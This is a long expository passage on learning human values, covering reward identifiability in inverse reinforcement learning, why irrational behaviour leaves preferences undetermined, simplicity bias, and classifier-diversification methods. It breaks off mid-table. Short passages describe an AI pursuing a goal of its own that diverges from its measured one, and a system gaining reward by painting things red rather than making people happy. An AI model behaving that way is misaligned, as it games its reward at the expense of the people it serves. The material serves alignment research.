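An observer who sees every optimal action in every state can determine a perfectly rational agent's reward function only up to optimality-preserving transformations. If the agent is noisily rational, its policy narrows the ambiguity to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. An observer who sees only trajectories, not the policy, also learns nothing about the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach. Even knowing the exact long-run value of every action would not rule out S′-redistribution.

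Skalse and colleagues also ask when an ambiguity matters. By their test, it is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result. An engineer who wants a robot to behave well in the same building can use either explanation, because the robot will correctly go left under both. In a fixed environment, most of the data sources they study provide enough information to compute an optimal policy.

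### The same ambiguity in a new environment

Potential shaping does no harm by itself when the rooms swap places, as long as the added term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The agent gets a shaped reward of 0.9 for entering room A, so after the swap it will get 0.9 for going right. But in training the left door never opened onto room B, so the learner can just as well attribute the 0.9 to going left, and no recorded trip contradicts this.

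Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's results differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any number, some reward function fits the old environment perfectly and gives that action exactly that average reward in the new one. There is therefore no limit to how wrong an inferred reward can be in the new environment. After the swap, both doors lead somewhere new, so the training data are compatible with any preference between them.

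This theorem assumes that rewards can depend on the next state. A designer could remove S′-redistribution by letting rewards depend only on the current state and action. But "going left is worth 0.9" is a reward for an action, so the learner still couldn't tell the door from the room.

With a stronger assumption, the noisy agent's policy can determine the rest of the reward function. Economists often pick an anchor action in each state and assume they know its reward. In the bus study, the anchor was replacing the engine, because the researcher could put a price on it. Kang calls this a normalisation, since it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. In the two-door building, however, a false anchor would lead to a wrong prediction. The only action in each room is to leave, and an economist who set its reward to zero in both rooms would conclude that going left is worth 0.9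 and predict the wrong door after the swap.

Machine-learning researchers have tried to train systems to separate reward from potential. In adversarial IRL, a classifier is trained to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a learned policy, and its scoring rule has one part for the reward and another for the shaping term. Kang finds that the reward part is reliable only under four conditions. The reward must depend on the state alone, actions must have deterministic results, the states must be suitably connected and covered by the data, and training must reach its exact optimum. If any of these fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. The first condition would rule out "going left is worth 1" before the learner had seen any data, which is right for someone who likes room A but wrong for a driver who keeps left because the law requires it.

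### What a second environment adds

A better remedy is to watch the same agent after the swap. Let d be how much more going left pays than going right, and m how much more room A pays than room B. In training, the agent went left 71% of the time, which means that

d + 0.9m = 0.9

If the agent goes right 71% of the time once the rooms have changed places, then

d − 0.9m = −0.9

Together, the two equations give d = 0 and m = 1, so the agent cares about the room. Either equation alone allows infinitely many combinations of d and m.

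The second environment can have the same layout as the first if the agent's patience differs. Suppose another agent with the same rewards uses the original building but is less patient, with γ = 0.5. If it values the room, its gain from going left falls to 0.5 and it goes left only 62% of the time. If it values the door, it still goes left 71% of the time. Cao and colleagues show that two agents with different discount rates are enough to identify the reward in a standard model from control theory, in which actions move the state linearly and rewards are quadratic.

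*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether a reward function can be identified from two noisily rational experts who share it but differ in their surroundings or discount factors. Each expert adds one unknown per state, for a total of 2|S| unknowns with |S| states, and the observed policies supply linear equations that connect them. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, which leaves one number free. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states, the rank was always 35, as the test requires. In a grid of 100 cells, two experts whose moves went astray to different degrees were also enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

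The two-door building fails this test even after the swap, because the agent would make the same choices if both rooms were worth 5 more. This doesn't matter as long as each door leads to one of the two rooms. But if one door opened onto the street, we could not tell from the earlier trips whether the agent would prefer a room to no room. Rolland and colleagues give a second, weaker test for such cases. Watching experts in two environments determines the best behaviour in a third exactly when also watching an expert in the third would not rule out any more reward functions.

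Some rewards cannot be inferred from choices, however many experts we observe. If the state includes something that changes by itself, such as the weather, we cannot tell from an agent's choices whether it likes sunshine, because nothing it does affects the sun. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is never identifiable in such an environment. In their test on a windy grid of 400 states, the reward function recovered from four experts moving under different wind patterns did not match the true one, but an agent trained on it still behaved optimally under a new pattern. The mismatch did no harm because the agent still could not control the wind. The result does not extend to an agent that gains control of something it previously could not change, like the law-enforcing machine that became able to change the law.

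Restricting the reward to a few known features can help too. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts for reasons outside its control. With unrestricted rewards, the matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed. Once they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, two environments were enough to identify it exactly. The assumption was true by construction in their model, but in cases of value splintering, people often do not know beforehand which features matter.

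### Teaching one reward in many environments

If a teacher can choose the environments, some will be much more useful than others. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study rewards that are weighted sums of features shared by all the environments. They prove that if trips in a second environment can differ in a way that no combination of differences between trips in the first can reproduce, then some wrong reward function passes every possible test in the first environment but fails in the second. The tests can use unlimited, error-free demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

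Their proof constructs the wrong reward function, as the two-door building illustrates. Let the features be going left and being in room A, with true weights (0, 1). In training, a trip to the left has discounted feature totals of (1, 0.9) and a trip to the right has (0, 0). Changing the weights in the direction (0.9, −1) changes neither trip's score, because 1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. One full step in that direction gives the weights (0.9, 0), which reward going left and give nothing for being in room A. After the swap, the totals are (1, 0) for left and (0, 0.9) for right, so the same change in weights affects the scores, and a change of more than half a step makes the agent choose the wrong door.

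Larian and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two small grids of white and grey cells. Both use the same reward, a weight for each colour, but the colours and the finishing cell are in different places. The best routes through the first grid narrow down the weights more than the best routes through the second. A learner taught only in the second grid can therefore fail in the first, while one taught in the first will do well in both. They also sample 200 two-by-three grids. Some restrict the weights to a narrow range, while others, typically those with more grey cells, leave a wide one.

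The teaching algorithm HSCOT first picks the environments that together rule out as many wrong reward functions as possible, then picks the most informative feedback within them. The experiment used 50 six-by-six grids, with 10 held out for testing, and was repeated 10 times. On the held-out grids, the learner lost no reward compared with the best policy, whichever type of feedback it had received. A learner that got the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen places did substantially worse. HSCOT used fewer environments, an average of 4.3 against 5.2 when the feedback consisted of demonstrations, so the benefit came from which environments it chose and not from using more of them. Emergency stops were the weakest form of feedback. In a second set of grids, which contained lava, they required 12 environments and still left errors in many layouts.

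The teacher in these experiments knows the true reward function and exactly how every training environment works, so it can calculate which environments would expose a mistake. People trying to convey their own values have no list of such environments, and would have to think of swapping the rooms before they knew that it mattered.

### Predicting an agent after a shift

An observer who knows an agent's reward function may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment, because the observer may not know what the agent believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an agent's past behaviour narrows down what it might do there. They assume that the agent maximises expected reward according to some causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the training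 environment.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its goal is for patients to recover, and it has learned how often they do. Each patient's blood pressure is recorded as 0 or 1, and 40% of the patients have a 1. Treatment 1 cures all of these and treatment 0 cures half of them. The AI then moves to patients who take another drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond to treatment with their blood pressure changed. The AI could believe that treatment 1 will cure anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new patients, and that treatment 0 will cure from 20% to 80%. Its estimate of the advantage of treatment 1 could therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so an observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

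The range narrows if the new situation was common in training. If 90% of the original patients had a blood pressure of 1, with the same cure rates among them, the AI would have to expect at least 90% to recover with treatment 1 and at most 55% with treatment 0. The observer could then be sure it would choose treatment 1. More generally, Bellot and colleagues show that data from several environments can tighten the bounds, much as adding a second building narrowed the possible reward functions.

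If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, any decision is consistent with past behaviour. Partial information helps a little. Suppose the new patients are older and 90% of them have a blood pressure of 1, for unknown reasons. For patients with that reading, the advantage of treatment 1 lies between −0.55 and 1.

These ranges all assume that the AI is pursuing the goal its trainers measured. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has adopted a goal of its own, which is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the measured one is. In the original example, where the second drug fixes everyone's blood pressure, the range is then −0.64 to 0.82 instead of −0.4 to 0.8. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals relate, the range is −1 to 1, and the AI might choose either treatment for any reason.

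## Why irrational choices leave values undetermined

The inference methods described so far assume an agent that chooses the best action, or at least chooses better actions more often, but people also make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. A system that assumed the student was rational might conclude that they wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated how long the work would take.

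Correcting for the wrong mistake can be just as bad. If the system assumed that the student overvalues the near future, it might infer that they enjoy long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues joke that it could then delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

In 2015, the AI researcher Paul Christiano posed what he called the easy goal inference problem. A system with unlimited computing power is given a table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and it must find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem was still wide open. A more accurate model of the person's behaviour only lets the system imitate the person better, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, the system also has to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard.

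### Three explanations of a cup of tea

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain behaviour using a pair made up of a planner p and a reward function R. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, so it includes all of a person's skill, biases and confusion. A pair fits if p(R) is the policy the person actually follows.

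Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee every morning. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Habit: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

An assistant would make tea if it accepted the first explanation and coffee if it accepted the second. It would have no reason to make either if it accepted the third.

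Watching the person in more situations does not show which explanation is right. Suppose they switch to coffee whenever tea costs more than £3. The rational explanation now includes a dislike of spending money. If we reverse the signs of all the rewards, the anti-rational planner predicts the same switch. The habit explanation also fits if the habit is "tea, unless it costs more than £3". Swapping the rooms in the two-door building revealed what the agent cared about only because the observer already knew how the agent chose.

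Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the person's complete policy, so watching more of their actions would add no information. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the policy. This ambiguity is worse than the one from potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, because here the observer can't tell whether the person wants a thing or its opposite.

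To assign probabilities to what the person prefers, the observer needs a prior belief about planners. Suppose the observer has no opinion about which drink the person prefers, but thinks the person is 99% likely to be rational and 1% likely to be anti-rational. After seeing the person choose tea, the observer should be 99% confident that they prefer it. If the observer had thought the two planners equally likely, that confidence would be 50%. Seeing the person choose tea a thousand more times would not change either figure, since a rational person who prefers tea and an anti-rational person who prefers something else would both choose tea every time.

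Caution does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues about regret, the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. Whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half the maximum possible regret. Suppose the rewards for tea and coffee can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If tea is worth −1 and coffee 1, an assistant that always makes tea loses 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, which is the lowest any policy can achieve.

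### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

The anti-rational planner and the habit look contrived. Scientists usually prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A diary that records "tea" ten thousand times has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A program that prints ten thousand randomly chosen drinks would have to contain more or less the whole list.

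If a planner and reward function together fit the person's behaviour, a program that outputs the pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to output the policy. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any such pair.

A program for the policy also needs only a few more lines to output a planner and reward pair. One such pair combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and uses a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner in this second pair gives a third. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. They fit the policy perfectly but give no information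 about which of the person's actions were mistakes.

So a degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the policy, which is at most slightly longer than any pair that fits. Suppose, for example, that the shortest program for the policy has a billion symbols and each conversion adds up to a thousand. Then every pair that fits has at least 999,999,000 symbols, and the degenerate pairs have at most 1,000,001,000. The true pair can therefore be at most 2,000 symbols shorter than a degenerate one, and it could be far longer.

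The same goes for the true pair and its reverse, which differ by two minus signs. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes someone who wants a good outcome and pursues it imperfectly from someone who wants a bad outcome but fails in a way that leads to the same choices.

Someone who trusted Occam's razor completely could still choose the pair that was a few symbols shorter, though differences that small depend on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable for this purpose. Occam's razor would work perfectly in a language where the single symbol "0" stood for the true pair, but only someone who already knew the true pair could design that language.

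Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. The habit pair is still simple if the measure counts running time as well as program length, and so are the other two pairs if the planner has access to the program that computes the reward. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the habit pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy pair. Rohin Shah finds the proof suggestive but has cautioned that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It does not clearly extend to every technique that machine-learning researchers use to favour simple solutions.

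### What remains unproved

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible. They conjecture that the true pair is much longer, but support this only with informal arguments.

One argument is that the true pair contains more information than the degenerate pairs. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The true pair would have to specify how strong this bias is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Judgements of rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in one study sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The true pair would have to settle what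 counts as rational, which the policy alone does not seem to do.

One critic replied that this shows only that the true pair is complex, not that it is more complex than the alternatives. The shortest way to generate a person's behaviour may be to compute what they want and then how they pursue it. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so they would then contain the true pair as well and be slightly longer. The critic added that the argument would also count against physics, because one can always "explain" the history of the universe with empty starting conditions and a single law that lists everything that happens.

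*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two physical theories make identical predictions, it does not matter in practice which one an engineer uses. The explanations of the tea drinker's choices also make identical predictions, but an assistant would act in opposite ways depending on which one it accepted. The critic replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and the answer depends on how they separate the laws from the starting conditions.

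The conjecture is unproved, as the critic says. But even if the true pair is the shortest, it would be only slightly shorter than the degenerate pairs, and the difference would depend on the programming language, so it would be a poor basis for deciding whether someone wants tea or hates it.

The theorem shows that inferring people's values from their behaviour requires an assumption from another source. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, which distinguishes between pairs with the same policy and which no observation of behaviour could confirm. They compare the result to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The theorem does not imply that people have no values or that nobody can predict them, nor does it condemn inverse reinforcement learning, which Armstrong has said he wants to make work.

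### How people read one another

People constantly infer each other's values, and they often agree. If the theorem applies to them too, they must share normative assumptions. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong suggests that people use their evolved machinery for empathy to model others as like themselves. This feels simple to them because they already have the machinery, but for an agent without it, full rationality would be a simpler theory. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that had watched all the world's video feeds and could predict people perfectly, yet still concluded that they were fully rational. "It would not be wrong", he adds, since its theory would fit everything that people do.

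Anchoring shows how detailed these shared assumptions are. In a post on answers, emotions and narratives in his series *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong compares three situations in which people offer more or less for the same product. In the first, they have just heard a random number. In the second, the seller has complimented or insulted them. In the third, the seller does the same and they know the exchange will be broadcast. Armstrong classifies the first as a bias, the third as perfectly rational and the second as something in between. The behaviour is the same each time, so the difference has to come from a view about what people can reasonably care about, which includes public humiliation but not a random number.

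If people share such assumptions, a system might learn them. *Figuring out what Alice wants* proposes extracting the assumptions people use when they interpret each other. These would help a system infer anyone's values, whereas learning one person's values would give it no information about anyone else's. The theorem would still hold, and the missing assumption would come from human psychology.

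Some readers of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* think a few obvious assumptions would be enough to infer a person's values from their choices. One commented that he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and took this as good evidence against any theory that he was anti-rational. But it is evidence only if we already assume that people don't want to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that it is easy to reject a particular bad explanation, but he thought so many others would remain that rejecting them all would amount to writing down the person's values by hand. The reader replied that each test removes large numbers of harmful reward functions at once. They didn't settle the disagreement because nobody had specified the tests precisely enough to try them.

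### Speech, regret and the workings of the mind

The theorem also applies to asking people what they want, because a person's complete policy already includes everything they would say. To infer values from the answers, someone has to assume that certain statements are true.

Armstrong examines one such assumption, that expressions of regret are sincere, in his post on regret in the *Normative assumptions* series. In his example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. If their regret is sincere, they prefer the sword. They could still be anti-rational, because a person who wanted the sword and wanted to lie about it might bungle the lie and tell the truth.

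Suppose the same person also repeatedly tries to get the sword. An anti-rational explanation would now need a planner that is good at getting swords and bad at lying, which is more complicated than one that is good at everything. Once we have used regret to determine which outcome the person wants, simplicity can help identify the planner.

It is useful to assume that expressed regret is sincere, but it isn't always. For example, the person may be speaking to a beloved but formal relative who has just given them the present. A system would need to distinguish sincere statements from lies. If it learned to do this from a database of known lies, other people would have to label them, and those labels would also be statements subject to bias.

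The theorem concerns policies, not the processes that produce them, so looking inside an agent can reveal more about its values than watching its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money, and call because she judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and call because she judges from his confident manner that his hand is better. Her action is the same in both cases, but anyone who could inspect the process behind it could tell them apart, provided they knew which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

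An agent's values can remain ambiguous even when its whole decision process is known. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent programmed only to keep pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then to keep pressing another. The agent might have wanted to press the first button all along, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. Or it might have wanted to press the second, and the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. The switch might also change what it enjoys. The same question arises when someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, since a system that assumes the buyer is rational will conclude that they really like the product.

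### Learning the mistakes

Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn biases instead of having a programmer specify them. Their demonstrators were programs, so the researchers knew the true rewards. Each program moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One planned perfectly and five had a bias. The short-sighted one did not take distant rewards into account. The overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping off course, and the underconfident one overestimated it. The other two overvalued immediate rewards, though one of them foresaw the temptation and took a detour to avoid it. The researchers also included a noisy version of each program, for a total of twelve demonstrators.

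A neural network served as the planner. It took a map and a reward function and produced a policy, and training could adjust the network, the rewards or both until the policy matched the demonstrator's. The researchers had 8,000 policies for each demonstrator. One method used the true rewards for 7,000 of them to learn the planner, then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. Another method used none of the true rewards and first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

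The researchers scored each method by computing the optimal plan for the rewards it inferred, then measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward that plan earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls changed.

| Method | Reward earned, average of all demonstrators | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
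| Assume it is noisily rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last method predicted behaviour best but recovered almost nothing of what the demonstrator wanted. We would expect this from the theorem, because other pairs fitted the data as well as the true one did. The two methods that learned successfully each made an extra assumption, either that some rewards were known or that the demonstrator was close to rational. Both also assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on every grid, though real people may have different biases in different kinds of task.

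Shah and colleagues concluded that using a neural network as a planner lowered scores far more than learning biases raised them. When they replaced the network with an exact planning calculation that assumed near-optimal choices, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the method that knew some rewards. The exact calculation also did better on all five biased demonstrators without noise. But it was better only when its assumption was roughly right. It earned only 8.7% on the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator and averaged 71.9% overall, well below either successful learning method.

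A known bias can even make values easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person always moves away from a hole, wherever the larger reward is, so an observer can't tell from their choice where that reward is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. *GRAIL* (2026) describes agents that consistently favour certain routes through a small grid with two possible goals. By modelling these habits directly, the system could tell which goal an agent was pursuing where a method based on optimal behaviour could not. The observer still has to know or learn how the bias affects the route to each goal, and can't learn this by watching someone whose goals are unknown.

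### Language models as a source of assumptions

Armstrong was left with the problem of how to give a machine human empathy. Language models partly solve it, because they have learned from a lot of text in which people explain what others want and what mistakes they make.

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person work on the same construction, but the robot does not know what the person is trying to build. For each possible goal, a language model predicts what the person would do. It then compares these predictions with what the person has done and estimates how likely each goal is. The language model supplies the planner, which avoids calculating an optimal policy for every goal. If the model instead predicted the actions of someone who always defeats their own purposes, the same moves would point to a different goal.

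*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses a language model to detect bias in the feedback that trains a reward model. The reward model improved even when the detection was imperfect. The paper also warns of paternalism, since the language model may overrule an explicitly stated preference. That risk follows from the theorem. Because feedback alone can't show whether an unusual answer is a mistake or an unusual taste, the language model has to apply its own standard.

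That standard is not neutral either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of the values in reward models to the language models developers build them from. Two systems given the same feedback from the same person could therefore reach different conclusions about what that person wants.

All these methods assume that a reward function exists. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions this, arguing that people have limited capacity to think, hold values they cannot compare on a single scale, and construct many of their preferences as they go along. On this view, it may be a mistake to divide a person into a planner and a reward function. Christiano had already suspected that progress in cognitive science might show that his question "wasn't well defined".

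In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin points out that people value things in many ways, and that AI systems could learn any of them. Someone might choose tea every morning, enjoy coffee more and believe that they ought to drink water. A system that knew all this would still need someone to decide which drink it should bring.

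## Learning several concepts that fit the same labels

A system has to find several possible values before anyone can decide which one it should pursue. A neural network trained in the usual way learns only one rule that fits its labels, and it tends to be the simplest one.

Aligned AI illustrated this with pictures of faces. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face had a red bar under it and every frowning face had a blue one. This is a complete correlation, which means that the two features always occur together in the labelled data. A classifier could fit the labels equally well by learning expressions or colours, but solid colour is much easier to detect. A classifier that had learned the colours would label a smiling face with a blue bar as frowning. If an AI system used that classifier to measure human happiness, it could get its reward by painting things red, without making anyone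 happier.

### Why the simplest feature wins

Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. To test its strength, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained four kinds of image network on 50,000 pictures, each combining a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. One class paired zeros with cars, and the other paired ones with trucks. All four networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the vehicles at random had no effect on the outputs, while replacing the digits at random reduced the predictions to guesswork. The vehicles were learnable too, since one of the networks could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when the vehicle was the only cue.

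The same researchers also built artificial data in which they could measure simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary between the two classes. A network trained on one simple feature and 249 complicated ones, all perfectly predictive, used only the simple one. The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was right only 95% of the time and the complicated ones were always right, and they got about 5% of new cases wrong.

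The network may still contain some information about the neglected feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* repeats the test with digits and vehicles, and finds that the top-ranked components of the trained networks respond to the vehicles. That would make the second concept easier to recover, but a network whose predictions don't depend on the vehicles will still fail when the digits and vehicles are no longer correlated.

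One explanation of simplicity bias treats learning as compression. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, suppose that a network picks the rule that allows the shortest description of its training labels. The description has to include the rule itself and a correction for whatever the rule predicts badly. Leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, the expected length is

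L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe rule p, N is the number of labelled examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label because the rule's predictions are imperfect. Suppose the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and the smile rule takes 1,100. If a few labelled faces have the wrong bar, so that the colour rule costs an extra 0.1 bits per label, the smile rule becomes cheaper after 10,000 examples. If the correlation is complete, D is zero for both rules, and the colour rule stays 1,000 bits cheaper however many examples there are.

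More data can therefore overcome simplicity bias only if some of it breaks the correlation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about data from several environments. If the misleading feature relates to the label in the same way in all of them, the reliable feature can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

Simplicity bias can also help networks avoid unreliable features. Marty and colleagues tested their theory on coloured handwritten digits, each with a watermark that could reveal which environment the picture came from. The theory predicts that a network with a moderate amount of data will use the digit's shape, because using the watermarks means memorising many arbitrary patterns, which take too many bits to describe. With enough data, the network should switch to the watermarks and do badly in a new environment. The networks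 changed features roughly as predicted, so a developer can't solve the problem just by making networks prefer complicated features.

### Training classifiers to disagree

Another approach is to train several classifiers at once. They must all fit the labelled pictures but give different answers on new, unlabelled ones. Suppose the new pictures include smiling faces with blue bars, and the first classifier has learned colours. A second classifier that must disagree with it about those faces can't use colour in the same way, so it has to find something else that fits the labels, such as expression. The developer can then choose between the two, for example by asking a person about one face on which they differ.

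Training the same network several times does not produce this variety. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found that groups of independently trained networks used only the simplest feature. The training has to reward disagreement explicitly, and two research groups published methods for this within weeks of each other.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced DivDis. It uses one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which acts as a separate classifier. Every head learns to predict the labels. On the unlabelled pictures, training also reduces the mutual information between the heads, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's:

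MI = D(p(y₁, y₂) ‖ p(y₁)p(y₂))

Here p(y₁, y₂) is how often each pair of predictions occurs, p(y₁)p(y₂) is how often it would occur if the heads were independent, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used to compare his models. The mutual information is zero when the heads are statistically independent. Lee and colleagues wanted independence because two heads can disagree on every picture and still use the same feature, as when one predicts "smiling" for red bars and the other predicts it for blue bars. Another loss term keeps each head's mix of predictions close to an expected one, which prevents any head from making the same prediction for every new picture.

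They tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds. Every labelled water bird was on a water background and every labelled land bird was on land, but the unlabelled pictures included all four combinations of bird and background. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination the classifier handles worst. An ordinary group of two networks scored 34.8%, and DivDis scored 82.4%. DivDis also exceeded 75% on the joined digits and vehicles, where the other methods did no better than guessing.

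The second method, D-BAT, comes from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*. It trains the first classifier in the usual way and then trains a second one to disagree with it. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to "smiling" for an unlabelled picture, the penalty is

−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two answers would differ if each were drawn at random from its classifier's probabilities. The penalty is zero when the answers are certain to differ and grows without limit as the probability that they differ approaches zero.

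Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this works in a simple case where two features, such as colour and shape, fit the labels equally well. If the first classifier uses only colour, and the unlabelled data are spread evenly over the combinations that never occur in the labelled data, the best second classifier uses only shape. In one of their experiments, each labelled digit had its own colour, and the test digits were coloured at random. A classifier trained in the ordinary way scored 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and the better of the two D-BAT classifiers scored 90.2%.

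D-BAT's results depended heavily on the choice of unlabelled pictures. On the joined digits and vehicles, it scored 73.3% when those pictures contained cars and trucks, and 58.0% when they contained other things, such as frogs and cats. Ordinary training scored 50.0%.

### The mix rate

Both methods make an assumption about the mix rate, which is the share of new cases on which the concepts differ. If 30 out of 100 new faces are smiling above a blue bar or frowning above a red one, the mix rate is 0.3.

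D-BAT trains the classifiers to differ on every unlabelled picture, so it suits a mix rate of 1. At lower mix rates, this conflicts with fitting the labels, because some unlabelled pictures show smiling faces with red bars, just like the labelled ones. The second classifier has to classify such a face as "smiling" to fit the labels and as "frowning" to disagree with the first. It can do both by using an irrelevant difference between the labelled and unlabelled pictures, such as a different camera. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen unlabelled set can introduce a new shortcut of this kind.

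DivDis is suited to the mix rate that independent features would produce. If half of the new faces are smiling and half of the bars are red, independent concepts differ half the time. If 80% of the faces are smiling and 80% of the bars are red, they differ 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32).

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* by changing how often zeros occurred with cars in the unlabelled data. As expected, D-BAT did best when the digit and the vehicle always conflicted, and DivDis did best when they conflicted half the time. Either method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy at other rates of conflict. Training more classifiers or changing the weight on disagreement did not recover the lost accuracy.

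### Disagreeing only on the most contested cases

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) describe a version for classifiers in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, and Aligned AI had earlier applied ACE to an agent that plays a video game. Even two classifiers that start out very similar differ slightly on some unlabelled pictures. ACE finds the pictures on which they already differ most and trains them to disagree more confidently on only those pictures.

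With two classifiers, there are two ways to disagree. The first can answer "frowning" and the second "smiling", which we can write as (0, 1), or the other way round, (1, 0). The loss adds a term for the labelled pictures to a term for the unlabelled ones. The labelled term is the usual one, which penalises each classifier for giving a low probability to the correct label. The unlabelled term is

(1/k₀₁) Σ [−log(1 − p₁) − log p₂] + (1/k₁₀) Σ [−log p₁ − log(1 − p₂)]

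The first sum runs over the k₀₁ pictures most likely to produce a (0, 1) disagreement, whose probability is (1 − p₁)p₂. The second runs over the k₁₀ pictures most likely to produce a (1, 0) disagreement, whose probability is p₁(1 − p₂). Each k is the number of unlabelled pictures multiplied by the lower bound for that kind of disagreement, rounded down. Researchers can also multiply each sum by a weight, which is omitted here.

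Suppose there are ten unlabelled pictures and the lower bound is 0.2, split equally between the two kinds of disagreement. Each kind then has a bound of 0.1, so ACE selects 10 × 0.1 = 1 picture for each.

| Picture | p₁ | p₂ | Probability of (0, 1) | Probability of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
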